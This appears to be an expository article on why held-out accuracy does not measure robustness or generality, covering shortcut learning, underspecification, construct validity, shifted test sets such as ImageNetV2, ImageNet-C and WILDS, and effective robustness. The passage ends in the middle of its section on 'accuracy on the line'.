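# Measuring the robustness and generality of learned systems beyond held-out accuracy

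## What held-out accuracy shows and what it leaves open

Machine learning builds computer systems by fitting them to examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. These systems, called models or learned systems, might name the animal in a photograph, flag a suspicious mole or answer questions in English. Before relying on one, people want to estimate how well it will do on new inputs. The usual estimate is held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on test items that the developers took from the same source as the training data but kept out of training.

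Held-out accuracy does not measure robustness or generality. Robustness is how well performance on the same task holds up when conditions change. Generality is how wide a range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, a system can do or learn to do. Researchers have proposed many measures of both, and most address a specific gap in held-out accuracy, so this section starts with what held-out accuracy guarantees and under what conditions.

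### The train/test split and its guarantee

Developers collect labelled examples, split them at random into a training set and a test set, fit the system to the training set and count its correct answers on the test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) says that "anything goes on the training set"; only test-set results determine the ranking. A benchmark is such a dataset together with a scoring rule, usually with a public table of results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had spent years funding projects that made grand promises about translation and vision. In 1966, for example, two researchers it funded asked students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. In the late 1980s, DARPA switched to narrow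 problems with public training data and unseen test data.

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs, and with which correct answer. If the test items are a random sample from a distribution, accuracy on them estimates the system's accuracy over the whole distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the uncertainty in this estimate. With a share p correct out of n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 10,000 items and 90% correct, the standard error is 0.003 and the margin is about 0.6 percentage points, so the accuracy over the whole distribution very probably lies between 89.4% and 90.6%. With 100 items and the same accuracy, the margin would be almost 6 points.

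Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together suffice for this inference. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent draws from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them for the precision the user needs. Violations are easy to miss. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. Answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. The naive formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points for Anthropic's models, and the corrected one gave 1.34. The same proportional correction would widen the 0.6-point margin above to 1.8 points.

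A margin also has to refer to a population, which people who publish scores often leave unstated. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a test's fixed list of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Two language models can differ reliably on the fixed list even when the evidence doesn't show a difference between them on the wider population.

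A held-out test's guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied its sample, however large the sample is. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images no longer come from that distribution, so the contract does not cover them. This difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets later is called a distribution shift. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). A million test items would shrink the margin of error on ID accuracy to 0.06 percentage points, but OOD accuracy would remain as unknown as before.

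### Shortcuts

A random split gives the test set the same incidental patterns as the training set. If most photographs of cows show grass, they do so in both sets, and a system that detects grass will score well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule a shortcut if it scores well on the usual test but fails when conditions change and such a pattern no longer holds. The paper demonstrates this with a simple neural network trained on pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned location, though it could also have solved the training task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

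Dermatologists sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious lesion with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier, already approved as a medical device in Europe, on photographs of 130 lesions (107 benign and 23 malignant), each taken with and without ink. The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the benign lesions as benign without ink, but 45.8% (49 of 107) with it. Cropping the marked photographs to the lesion raised this to 97.2%.

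Because each lesion served as its own comparison, little besides the ink can explain the drop. Why the system reacted to ink is less certain, though the researchers suggest that marked melanomas may have been common in its training images. The choice of metric also matters. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign lesion, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, even though the system was now raising false alarms on more than half of the benign lesions.

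Image classifiers can also fail when an animal appears against an unfamiliar background. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach and may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) measured the problem with pictures from twenty camera traps, automatic cameras that each watch one fixed spot, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. The classifier's error rate was 19.06% at sites in the training data and 41.04% at new sites. This comparison is looser than the one with ink because a new site changes the angles and light as well as the background, and the error rates alone do not show how much each contributed.

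Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) identify three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on in-distribution data but fails under shift, a feature whose link with the correct answer is not causal, and a feature that an adversary can easily disturb. The first, from Geirhos and colleagues, is more practical because a tester can check it from a system's answers without a causal theory of the task. Li and colleagues also write that shortcuts persist in larger models, although for language models they base this on work from 2024.

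### Underspecification, and training data that reward the wrong rule

Suppose two classifiers sort equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. The first uses the animal's shape and is right 95% of the time, wherever the photograph comes from. The second uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs. Each classifier gets about 9,500 of 10,000 held-out photographs right.

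On photographs with random backgrounds, the shape classifier still scores 95%, and the background classifier scores 50%. If 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background classifier drops to 5%. Its accuracy always equals the share of photographs that show a cow on grass or a camel on sand.

The held-out set already contains photographs that distinguish the two classifiers. In about 500 of its 10,000 photographs, the background doesn't match the animal. The background classifier gets all of these wrong, while the shape classifier gets about 475 right if its mistakes are unrelated to the background. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because these photographs make up only one twentieth of the set.

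A developer who selects systems by held-out accuracy alone has no reason to prefer one of these classifiers to the other. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can produce many systems with equal held-out accuracy but different behaviour elsewhere. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which many solutions can satisfy. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which system training produces. The seed is a number that fixes details such as the network's starting weights, and they found that changing it alone can alter how a system behaves under stress.

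The problem is different when the wrong rule is more accurate on the training data. Suppose that in the toy example the background agrees with the animal 97% of the time, the shape classifier is still 95% accurate, and the two cues err independently. The cues then disagree in 7.7% of all photographs, with the background right in 4.85% and the shape in 2.85%. Even a system with access to both cues does best on the held-out test by following the background, and neither further training runs nor more data from the same source will help. If the background agrees with the animal only 93% of the time, held-out accuracy correctly favours shape by 2 points, and the choice is left to chance only when the two cues are almost equally accurate.

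D'Amour and colleagues treat the ink marks as a case where a classifier scores better by learning the wrong rule. A doctor who marks a lesion may know things the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carries information about the diagnosis, and a classifier that ignored it would lose accuracy on the held-out test. But the classifier is supposed to help the doctor judge the lesion, and in use the lesion may not have been marked yet.

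When the data favor the wrong rule, the developer has to change the data, for example by using pictures of unmarked lesions or by cropping the pictures. When the procedure is underspecified, it may already be able to return a good system, but the developer needs a further requirement to select that system. D'Amour and colleagues find that adding such a requirement need not lower held-out accuracy.

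Retraining with several seeds helps to tell whether the data reward the wrong rule or the training procedure is underspecified. Failures that vary between the copies point to underspecification. If the copies all fail in much the same way, the data may reward the wrong rule, but the copies may instead share a bias. In the star-and-moon pictures, the data favoured neither shape nor location, yet a network whose design makes location easy to learn could pick location on every run.

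### Robustness and generality

Every test so far has varied the conditions of a single task, so each is a test of robustness. This includes the camera-trap test, because the new cameras were in the same region and photographed the same species. A test of generality would give the classifier five labelled pictures of a species that was not in its training data, or give it a different task, such as counting the animals in a herd.

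A system can be robust without being general, or general without being robust. A postcode reader may cope with any handwriting and be useless for everything else. A language model may translate, summarise and write code, yet change its answer when a user rewords the question. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat this sensitivity to small changes in wording as well established. A high score for either property is therefore no evidence of the other.

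The line between robustness and generality depends on how one describes the task. If the task is to name the species in any photograph from the region, a new camera is a change of conditions and tests robustness, while a new continent, with animals absent from the training data, tests generality. If the task is to name the species in any photograph at all, the new continent is also a change of conditions and tests robustness. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to keep arguments about this line short. They treat robustness as a causal notion, in which a score is robust to a named change if it stays sufficiently stable when somebody makes that change. On this account, a claim that a system is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the change and how much the score may vary.

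### Writing down the claim

The first step in any evaluation is therefore to write down the claim it will test. The tester has to decide what may change, what must stay the same, and whether the average, a subgroup or the worst case matters. For the melanoma classifier, one claim might be that adding or removing ink around a lesion must not change its classification, and that the share of benign lesions classified as benign may fall by at most two percentage points. Unlike "works well in the clinic", this claim is specific enough to refute, and the results of the 2019 study would refute it.

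The last of those choices can reverse the judgment of a system. The background classifier averages 95% accuracy on its home data, but its accuracy there on cows standing on sand is zero. A company sorting holiday photographs may accept that failure, but a vet in a dry country would not. If someone has a motive to fool the system, neither figure is the relevant one, because they will look for a single input that fails.

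Many claims name an ability but no conditions, such as the claim that a model can reason or that computers have become better at recognising images. Anyone testing such a claim has to check the score's construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to a word problem, and the answer must exactly match the right one. But a pupil or a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to solve the problems, and may have seen them before. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid for performance on school mathematics problems, and ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

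Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this kind of judgement into a procedure. A score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions, so the evaluator should state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs whose competition task has 1,000 classes. Between 2010 and 2015, the reported error rate on this task fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. They ask whether this means computers had become better at classifying images in general.

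Accuracy on the ImageNet test set is good evidence of accuracy on more photographs of the same kind, though years of reusing the test set raise some concern. The scores themselves do not carry over to other image collections. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept the same ranking. The labels and scoring also limit what ImageNet accuracy shows about image classification in general. Roughly a fifth of the pictures have several plausible labels, but the dataset allows only one. The competition also gave credit if any of five guesses matched the label, so a list with the right breed of schnauzer, a tiger and a shovel counts as correct, while a list with two similar breeds of schnauzer but not the right one counts as an error.

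Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better than others, but not about how often a model will err elsewhere. A ranking may be enough to follow a research field's progress, but a hospital deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know its error rate.

Few benchmark papers argue this fully that their benchmark measures what it is meant to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages reflect only what was reported. A benchmark can be sound without a written defense, but readers then have no basis for judging what its scores mean.

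Scores from many models offer a more direct check. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models alike, and more alike than benchmarks for different abilities do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

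Model size could explain the result on capabilities. The open models in the sample ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and if large models are better at nearly everything, all the rankings will look alike even where the abilities differ. The BBQ result is more concerning. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model, so a developer could improve the published figure for bias by making the model better at reasoning.

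The table pairs each kind of claim with the measure that tests it.

| Claim about the system | Measure that tests it |
|---|---|
| It is right this often on new data from the same source | Held-out accuracy, with its margin |
| Its average holds up under a named change of conditions | Accuracy on a shifted test set, compared with what ordinary accuracy predicts |
| No important group of cases does much worse than the rest | Worst-group accuracy: accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst |
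| A detail that should not matter does not change the answer | Stress test on paired inputs that differ only in that detail |
| No input within stated limits makes it fail | Search for the worst case |
| It succeeds every time, not just usually | Repeated runs of the same task |
| It can take on a new task from a handful of examples | Few-shot transfer |
| It learns unfamiliar tasks quickly | Learning efficiency: performance relative to the experience it needed |
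| Its score reflects the ability in the benchmark's name | Evidence of construct validity, such as agreement with other tests of that ability and not with tests of different ones |

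## Measuring accuracy on shifted test sets

To test whether a system's average accuracy holds up when conditions change, a tester needs a second test set that contains the change. The simplest measure subtracts one score from the other:

raw gap = ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on the original held-out test set, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on a shifted one. A gap between the two can come from a weakness in the model, from how people chose the new items, or both, so the method of building the test set matters. People build these sets by collecting the data again, altering existing inputs, or sampling places and people missing from the training data. Most of the best-known scores are now dated because they come from models built between 2012 and 2023, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

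### Collecting the data again

The mildest shift comes from repeating the original data collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took candidate photographs uploaded during a similar period from Flickr, the source of the original photographs. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked out those that showed a given class. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

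The drop of 11 to 14 points mentioned earlier comes from this test set. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the 95% margin for 10,000 photographs is at most one point. Overuse of the old test set is a more plausible cause. For almost ten years, developers had chosen designs and settings by their scores on the same images. But in that case the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained little on fresh photographs. Instead, a straight line fits the two scores closely across all the models:

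new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that overuse of the old test set could still have caused the same drop in accuracy for every model, which would not be visible in this trend.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drop in accuracy mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder. The paper uses the share of workers who had selected each picture to build three versions of the test set. In the standard version, the average share was 0.73, close to the 0.71 measured for the original photographs, and models lost an average of 11.8 points relative to the original test set. In a version limited to pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, they lost 3.2 points. In a version made of the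 ten most-selected pictures in each class, they gained 2.1 points. All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet the choice between them changed average accuracy by up to 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and best post-AlexNet networks in the study.

A model's lower accuracy on a new test set is weak evidence against the model if people find the new set harder too. Recht and colleagues checked for this with CIFAR-10, a set of very small images that they had rebuilt in the same way. On the images that the models most often misclassified, human accuracy hardly changed between the old and new sets.

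### Corrupting existing inputs

Altering existing photographs gives the tester more control over the change. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, includes noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Each corrupted picture keeps its original label, so the tester can compare a model's errors on the same photographs with and without the corruption. Saving the files adds a little JPEG compression to every picture, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of each corruption.

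Some corruptions do more damage than others. Fog often hides an object, while a change in brightness rarely does. To make the error rates more comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide them by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] ÷ [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet, the baseline, scores 100% by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would work, though a different one would weight the corruptions differently and could reverse a close ranking.

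ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had an mCE of 76.7%. Its error rate on clean pictures was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its error was therefore lower than AlexNet's by almost half on clean pictures, but by less than a quarter on corrupted ones.

The mCE rewards a model for being accurate in the first place as well as for withstanding corruption. A second measure, the relative mCE, first subtracts each model's clean error rate:

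relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − E_clean)] ÷ [sum over s of (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean)]

Suppose that on one corruption AlexNet averages 80% error over the five severities and ResNet-50 averages 60%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, but its relative corruption error is 99%, because its error rate rose 36.1 points from its clean level and AlexNet's rose 36.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found over the whole benchmark that, from AlexNet to ResNet, networks had become more accurate on corrupted pictures but their relative robustness had hardly changed.

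ImageNet-C is meant to test corruptions that are new to the model, so researchers are discouraged from training on them and asked to disclose it if they do. A model trained on artificial fog may do well on it for that reason alone.

### Sampling new places, hospitals and users

Shifts in real use rarely change only one thing. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to get closer to everyday conditions by randomising the background, object rotation and camera viewpoint. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), crowd workers used a phone app to take the collection's 50,000 images, which span 313 categories. Barbu and colleagues reported that performance dropped by 40% to 45% compared with other benchmarks.

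Part of that drop came from the test procedure. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, pointed out that many scenes contain several objects, while the models had to name only one. When he ran the models on the isolated object instead of the whole scene, he recovered around 10% to 15% of the performance loss, but a large drop remained.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets in which the shift comes from practical use. In one of them, Camelyon17, the model has to detect tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on slides from a hospital it had not seen. Accuracy at the unseen hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, so a single run could have given a very different gap.

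A raw gap of this kind mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new items. Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which a model must find each head of wheat in photographs of fields. They trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the task harder for any model. To separate the two effects, they kept the test photographs fixed and changed the training data. A model trained partly on fields from the test regions scored 63.3%, while one trained without them scored 49.6%. Since both were tested on the same kind of photographs, difficulty cannot account for most of the 13.7-point gap. But this comparison requires many labelled examples from the new place, and in the tumour task Koh and colleagues instead compared scores on slides from different hospitals. Some of the 22.9-point gap in that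 task may reflect harder slides.

The gaps in WILDS are also hard to compare with each other. For product reviews, the ordinary score is average accuracy (71.9%), and the shifted score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile (53.8%). Some of that gap would exist without any shift, because accuracy varies between reviewers. WILDS doesn't show how often real shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop and left out several with a small one, such as road scenes from new locations.

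If a dataset covers several places or styles, a tester can leave each one out of training in turn and test on it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven such image datasets. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The tester trains a model on three of these styles, tests it on the fourth, repeats this for each style, and averages the results.

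The way researchers choose training settings can spoil the test. If a researcher tries twenty settings and keeps the one that does best on sketches, the sketches are no longer fully unfamiliar, because they influenced the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose settings: by accuracy on held-out examples from the training styles, by accuracy on a training style left out for this purpose, and by accuracy on the test style itself. They do not consider the last a valid benchmarking method, and they argue that a training method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

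They trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples, did as well as or better than eight methods, most of them designed for unfamiliar domains. It also beat the best published result on PACS (85.7% to 84.5%), but that comparison is less fair because they used a larger network than most earlier work. Koh and colleagues likewise found that specialised methods gave little or no improvement on nine of their ten datasets.

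### Effective and relative robustness

A model with a smaller raw gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy can still be less accurate on the shifted test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses less, but the second is more accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

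The expectation comes from a baseline fit. The researcher tests many standard models on both test sets and fits a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the part of a model's shifted accuracy that this prediction leaves unexplained:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

A standard model lies near the curve and scores about zero. Positive effective robustness does not make a change to the model worthwhile, however, because the change may have lowered both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the modified model with the one it came from:

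relative robustness = shifted accuracy after the change − shifted accuracy before it

Suppose the baseline fit predicts shifted accuracy as 1.1 × ordinary accuracy − 20 points, which is close to the line for ImageNetV2. A standard model has 76% ordinary accuracy and 63.6% shifted accuracy, as the fit predicts. A modified version has 74% ordinary accuracy and 65% shifted accuracy. The fit predicts 61.4% for a model with 74% ordinary accuracy, so the modified version has an effective robustness of 3.6 points. Its relative robustness is 65 − 63.6, or 1.4 points. The two figures differ by 2.2 points because the modification lowers ordinary accuracy by 2 points, which lowers the prediction by 2.2. The table adds two more models.

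| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Raw gap | Predicted by the fit | Effective robustness | Change from the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 63.6% | 12.4 | 63.6% | 0 | n/a |
| Modified | 74% | 65.0% | 9.0 | 61.4% | 3.6 | +1.4 |
| Heavily modified | 66% | 56.0% | 10.0 | 52.6% | 3.4 | −7.6 |
| Larger standard model | 84% | 72.4% | 11.6 | 72.4% | 0 | +8.8 |

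The heavily modified model has a smaller raw gap than the standard model and positive effective robustness, but it is worse on both test sets, so nobody should prefer it. The larger standard model has no effective robustness, yet it is the best choice for someone who wants correct answers on the shifted data. Researchers can use effective robustness to test whether a technique adds something beyond general accuracy, but a buyer should look at shifted accuracy first.

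### Why the fit uses transformed accuracies

A straight line fitted to plain percentages works only over a limited range. The line in the example predicts a negative accuracy under shift for any model with ordinary accuracy below 18%, and only 90% for a model with perfect ordinary accuracy. The same gain in percentage points also removes a larger share of a model's errors when accuracy is higher. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half.

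Taori and colleagues therefore fit a straight line to the accuracies after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 long and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75 long. They convert the line's prediction back into a percentage and subtract it from the model's actual accuracy, so effective robustness is still in percentage points.

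Recht and colleagues had used a similar transformation, the probit, and described a simple way in which a straight line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each model has a skill s, and its chance of getting a picture right is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy on the whole set works out as:

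accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit transformation inverts Φ and leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill s. The transformed scores on one test set are therefore a linear function of those on another, even if the two sets have different μ and σ. If only the average difficulty μ differs, every model's score shifts by the same amount on the probit scale.

The same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by different amounts depending on where a model starts. A shift that takes a model from 76% to 63.6% would take one at 50% down to 36%, a loss of 14 percentage points, and one at 90% down to about 82%, a loss of 8. The better model loses fewer points, although neither has any special resistance to the shift. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true cause of the pattern.

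Shifted accuracy can rise almost linearly with ordinary accuracy, a pattern later called "accuracy on the line." The pattern has been observed for particular models and test sets, and on some shifts it fails or reverses.

### Which changes raised effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fit baselines to 78 standard models and compared the other models with those baselines. The others included models trained with methods meant to make them robust and 30 models trained on much more data. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00, where 1 means ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy exactly). For ObjectNet, r² was 0.95, and for one of the sets of video frames it was 0.83.

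Most robustness techniques helped little on unaltered photographs. Many models had high effective robustness on artificial corruptions, but this correlated only weakly (0.24) with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. In one example from the extended version of *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when the saturation changed, while a baseline model lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, however, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the baseline.

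Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs altered to fool it, shows why effective and relative robustness should be considered together. One test set used short runs of video frames that look alike to people, and counted a run as wrong if the model failed on any frame. On this test set, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy from frame to frame, but a ResNet-50 without adversarial training still got more of the runs right.

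Training on larger and more varied data was the only change that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5 points of effective robustness, and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1. The amount of data alone does not seem to explain these gains, because another network trained on 300 million pictures, about 300 times as many as standard models use, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

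Two experiments in the extended version support this reading. Taori and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet training pictures by factors of 2 to 32, and separately cut the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125. Both cuts changed accuracy, but the models stayed on the baseline curve. More pictures of the same kind moved a model along the curve, and only pictures of other kinds seemed able to move it above the curve. The experiments are not conclusive because they only made the data smaller. As Taori and colleagues note, extra data might begin to help only after ordinary accuracy is nearly saturated.

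On one test set, ImageNet-A, accuracy did not follow a single linear trend with ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. This filter made the test hard for one generation of models, and slightly better models improved on it quickly. A low score on a filtered test set may therefore reflect the choice of filtering model more than the shift.

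### Comparing models with different training data

Measuring effective robustness requires a test set drawn from the same distribution as the model's training data, and ImageNet's test set meets that requirement only for models trained on ImageNet. This became a problem with CLIP models, which learn from web images paired with captions. They can classify a picture by matching it to class names, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. On the usual measure, they seemed far more robust than any earlier classifier.

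*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this result depended on the choice of ordinary test set. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the ordinary test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was made from YFCC. The ranking reversed because a model scores relatively low on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts a low shifted accuracy, which the model easily exceeds.

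Their correction uses one ordinary test set for each source of training data. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ordinary tests, the new baseline is:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting a plane to the accuracies of many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. Effective robustness is still actual minus predicted accuracy. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. For CLIP models trained on YFCC, it fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

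Adding a second predictor always improves a fit somewhat, but that alone cannot explain an improvement this large. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, r² for the LAION comparison rose from 0.216 to 0.982. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used to fit the plane, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. On ImageNet-R, however, these models still scored 7.5 points above the prediction.

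Users still benefit from the advantage that disappears in this calculation. On ImageNet-R, the same ready-made models were almost 40 points more accurate than the single-test baseline predicted from their ImageNet accuracy, so someone who needs to classify paintings has good reason to use them. The correction attributes this advantage to training data that more closely resemble the test, rather than to a training method that makes models robust.

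### When the training data are unknown

Shi and colleagues state that their method requires knowing all the data each model was trained on. If a large model's training data is private, a tester cannot choose the right ordinary test sets, and so cannot compute the corrected measure.

Testers cannot tell whether a test set is shifted for a model without knowing what the model was trained on. Sketches are out of distribution for a model that has seen only ImageNet photographs, but a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen many sketches. Taori and colleagues met this problem with ImageNet-R, on which some models with extra training data reached up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. The extended version of their paper notes that nobody could tell how many renditions were among the billion Instagram pictures used for training. If there were many, the result shows how much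 a model gains from training on renditions, but if there were almost none, it shows that a model can learn to recognise a painted dog from photographs of dogs.

A model may classify sketches accurately because it trained on sketches or because it generalized from photographs alone. The reason doesn't matter to someone who only wants to sort sketches, but it does matter for predicting how the model will handle other kinds of images. Accuracy on sketches gives little reason to expect accuracy on thermal images if the model trained on sketches, and somewhat more reason if it trained only on photographs.

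One response is to define the shift without referring to the training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka's causal account of robustness allows this because it concerns only whether a score stays stable under a named change. A tester can photograph the same objects at noon and at dusk and report how far accuracy falls, whatever the model trained on. NIST's distinction between a fixed list of questions and the wider population of similar ones also refers only to the test questions. Copies of the test items in the training data could still inflate such scores, and a small drop at dusk is no evidence of how accuracy would change in fog.

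This approach does not test whether a model performs well under conditions absent from its training. Testing this requires models with known training data, so Shi and colleagues trained many of their own on public datasets. Their findings may not apply to much larger commercial models.

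## Checking whether a shifted test set exposes shortcuts

A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on a shifted test set if the shortcut works there too. A classifier that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would look robust on photographs from a new country if the cows there also stood on grass. A high score on the shifted set is evidence against a shortcut only if the pattern behind the shortcut no longer holds in that set.

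Testers can easily forget to check whether a shifted test set exposes shortcuts, because models that are more accurate on the original test set are often more accurate on the shifted one too. Researchers have often taken this pattern, called "accuracy on the line", as a sign that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to modern image networks. For each pair of test sets, they trained many models on data from the first set's distribution and plotted each model's accuracy on one set against its accuracy on the other, using the probit scale. The points fell close to a straight line for rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 (r² of up to 0.997), for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog (0.990) and for satellite photographs from later years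 (0.984). Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings moved a model along the same line.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write the pattern as a formal condition. For some slope a and small tolerance ε, every model satisfies:

|Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε

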